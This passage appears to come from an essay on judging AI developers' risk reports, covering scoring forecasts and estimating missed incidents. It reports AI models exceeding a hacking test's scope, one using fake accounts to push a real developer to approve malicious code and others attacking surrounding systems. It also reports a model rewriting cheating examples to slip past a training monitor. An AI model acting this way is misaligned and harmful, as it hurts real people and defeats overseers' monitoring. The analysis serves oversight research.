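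Bad behaviour in a test remains useful evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that during AISI's hacking test in July, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one run it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that its grounds for this were invalid. In replications, it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

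Newer models did better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Astra never attacked the surrounding systems in the test where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time, but here too, Astra may be better behaved or may have recognised a scenario based on a famous incident. OpenAI was right to add monitoring as well.

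### Why the record is hard to interpret

Nobody can observe harm that a report prevented. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, criminals might have used it for a devastating attack, or defenders might have repaired their systems in time, and there is no way to know what would have happened.

There are also very few cases. Suppose good reporting halves the chance that a developer has a serious incident in a given quarter, from 40% to 20%, and a researcher compares ten quarters with good reports to ten without. The ten with good reports would still have at least as many incidents as the other ten about 22% of the time. The real record is harder to use because every developer changed its models, monitoring and reports at once.

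All seven cases in the first table come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have disclosed a lot. Companies have an obvious reason to publicise a pause that makes them look careful, and to stay quiet about an assessment that executives overruled. Successes may also go unreported, because companies rarely announce that an engineer found a bad dataset and deleted it the next day. The seven cases can therefore show that each step is possible and where it has failed, but not how often reports work.

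Mowshowitz was originally sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but changed his mind because they disclosed so many embarrassing errors. Such disclosure is useful because outsiders such as Redwood can suggest fixes only for errors they know about, but it is different from catching a risk before harm.

### How to score a report

Bowman and colleagues' report gives a "very low" rating without a probability, so nobody can score the rating for accuracy. Forecasts of smaller events, such as break-ins by AI agents, can still be scored.

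One standard method is the Brier score. If a developer gives an event the probability *p*, its penalty is

(p − 1)² if the event happens, and p² if it doesn't

A developer that gave a 5% chance to one of its agents breaking into an outside system next quarter would get a penalty of 0.90 if that happened. One that had said 40% would get 0.36. The method rewards honesty on average. If the true chance is 30%, saying 30% leads to an expected penalty of 0.21, while saying 5% leads to 0.27. A regulator would have to choose the questions, or developers would predict things they were already sure of. The regulator would also need its own access to the logs, because a developer that failed to notice a break-in would otherwise get a lower penalty.

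AISI has done something similar without a formal score. In May 2026 it published a forecast of how overseeing AI could become more difficult, based partly on 25 expert interviews. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises the forecast. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, checked it against tests of new models seven months later. Many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Each new risk report could similarly begin with a page comparing the last report's expectations with what happened.

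Developers can also test their safeguards on cases where the right answer is known. Anthropic ran part of its training monitor on realistic examples of models cheating at their tasks, and it caught about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. When Mythos Preview could use the monitor's reasoning to rewrite the examples up to 50 times, about 40% of the examples that had been reliably caught no longer raised a serious alarm. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard. Reporting both figures for every new model would show whether the monitor still worked as models changed.

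Repeating an assessment independently would catch errors of judgement as well as missed facts. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on its own tests, passages missing from the public report and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. This evidence allowed METR to accept the report's rating while rejecting the reasoning behind it.

Incidents found more than once can give a rough estimate of how many were missed. Suppose two teams search the same logs independently. One finds 12 serious incidents, the other finds 10, and six were found by both. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so its 10 are probably about half of all the incidents, which makes the total about 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four are still missing. If both teams overlook the same kinds of incident, the true number is higher, so the second team should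 use different methods and preferably a different company's model.
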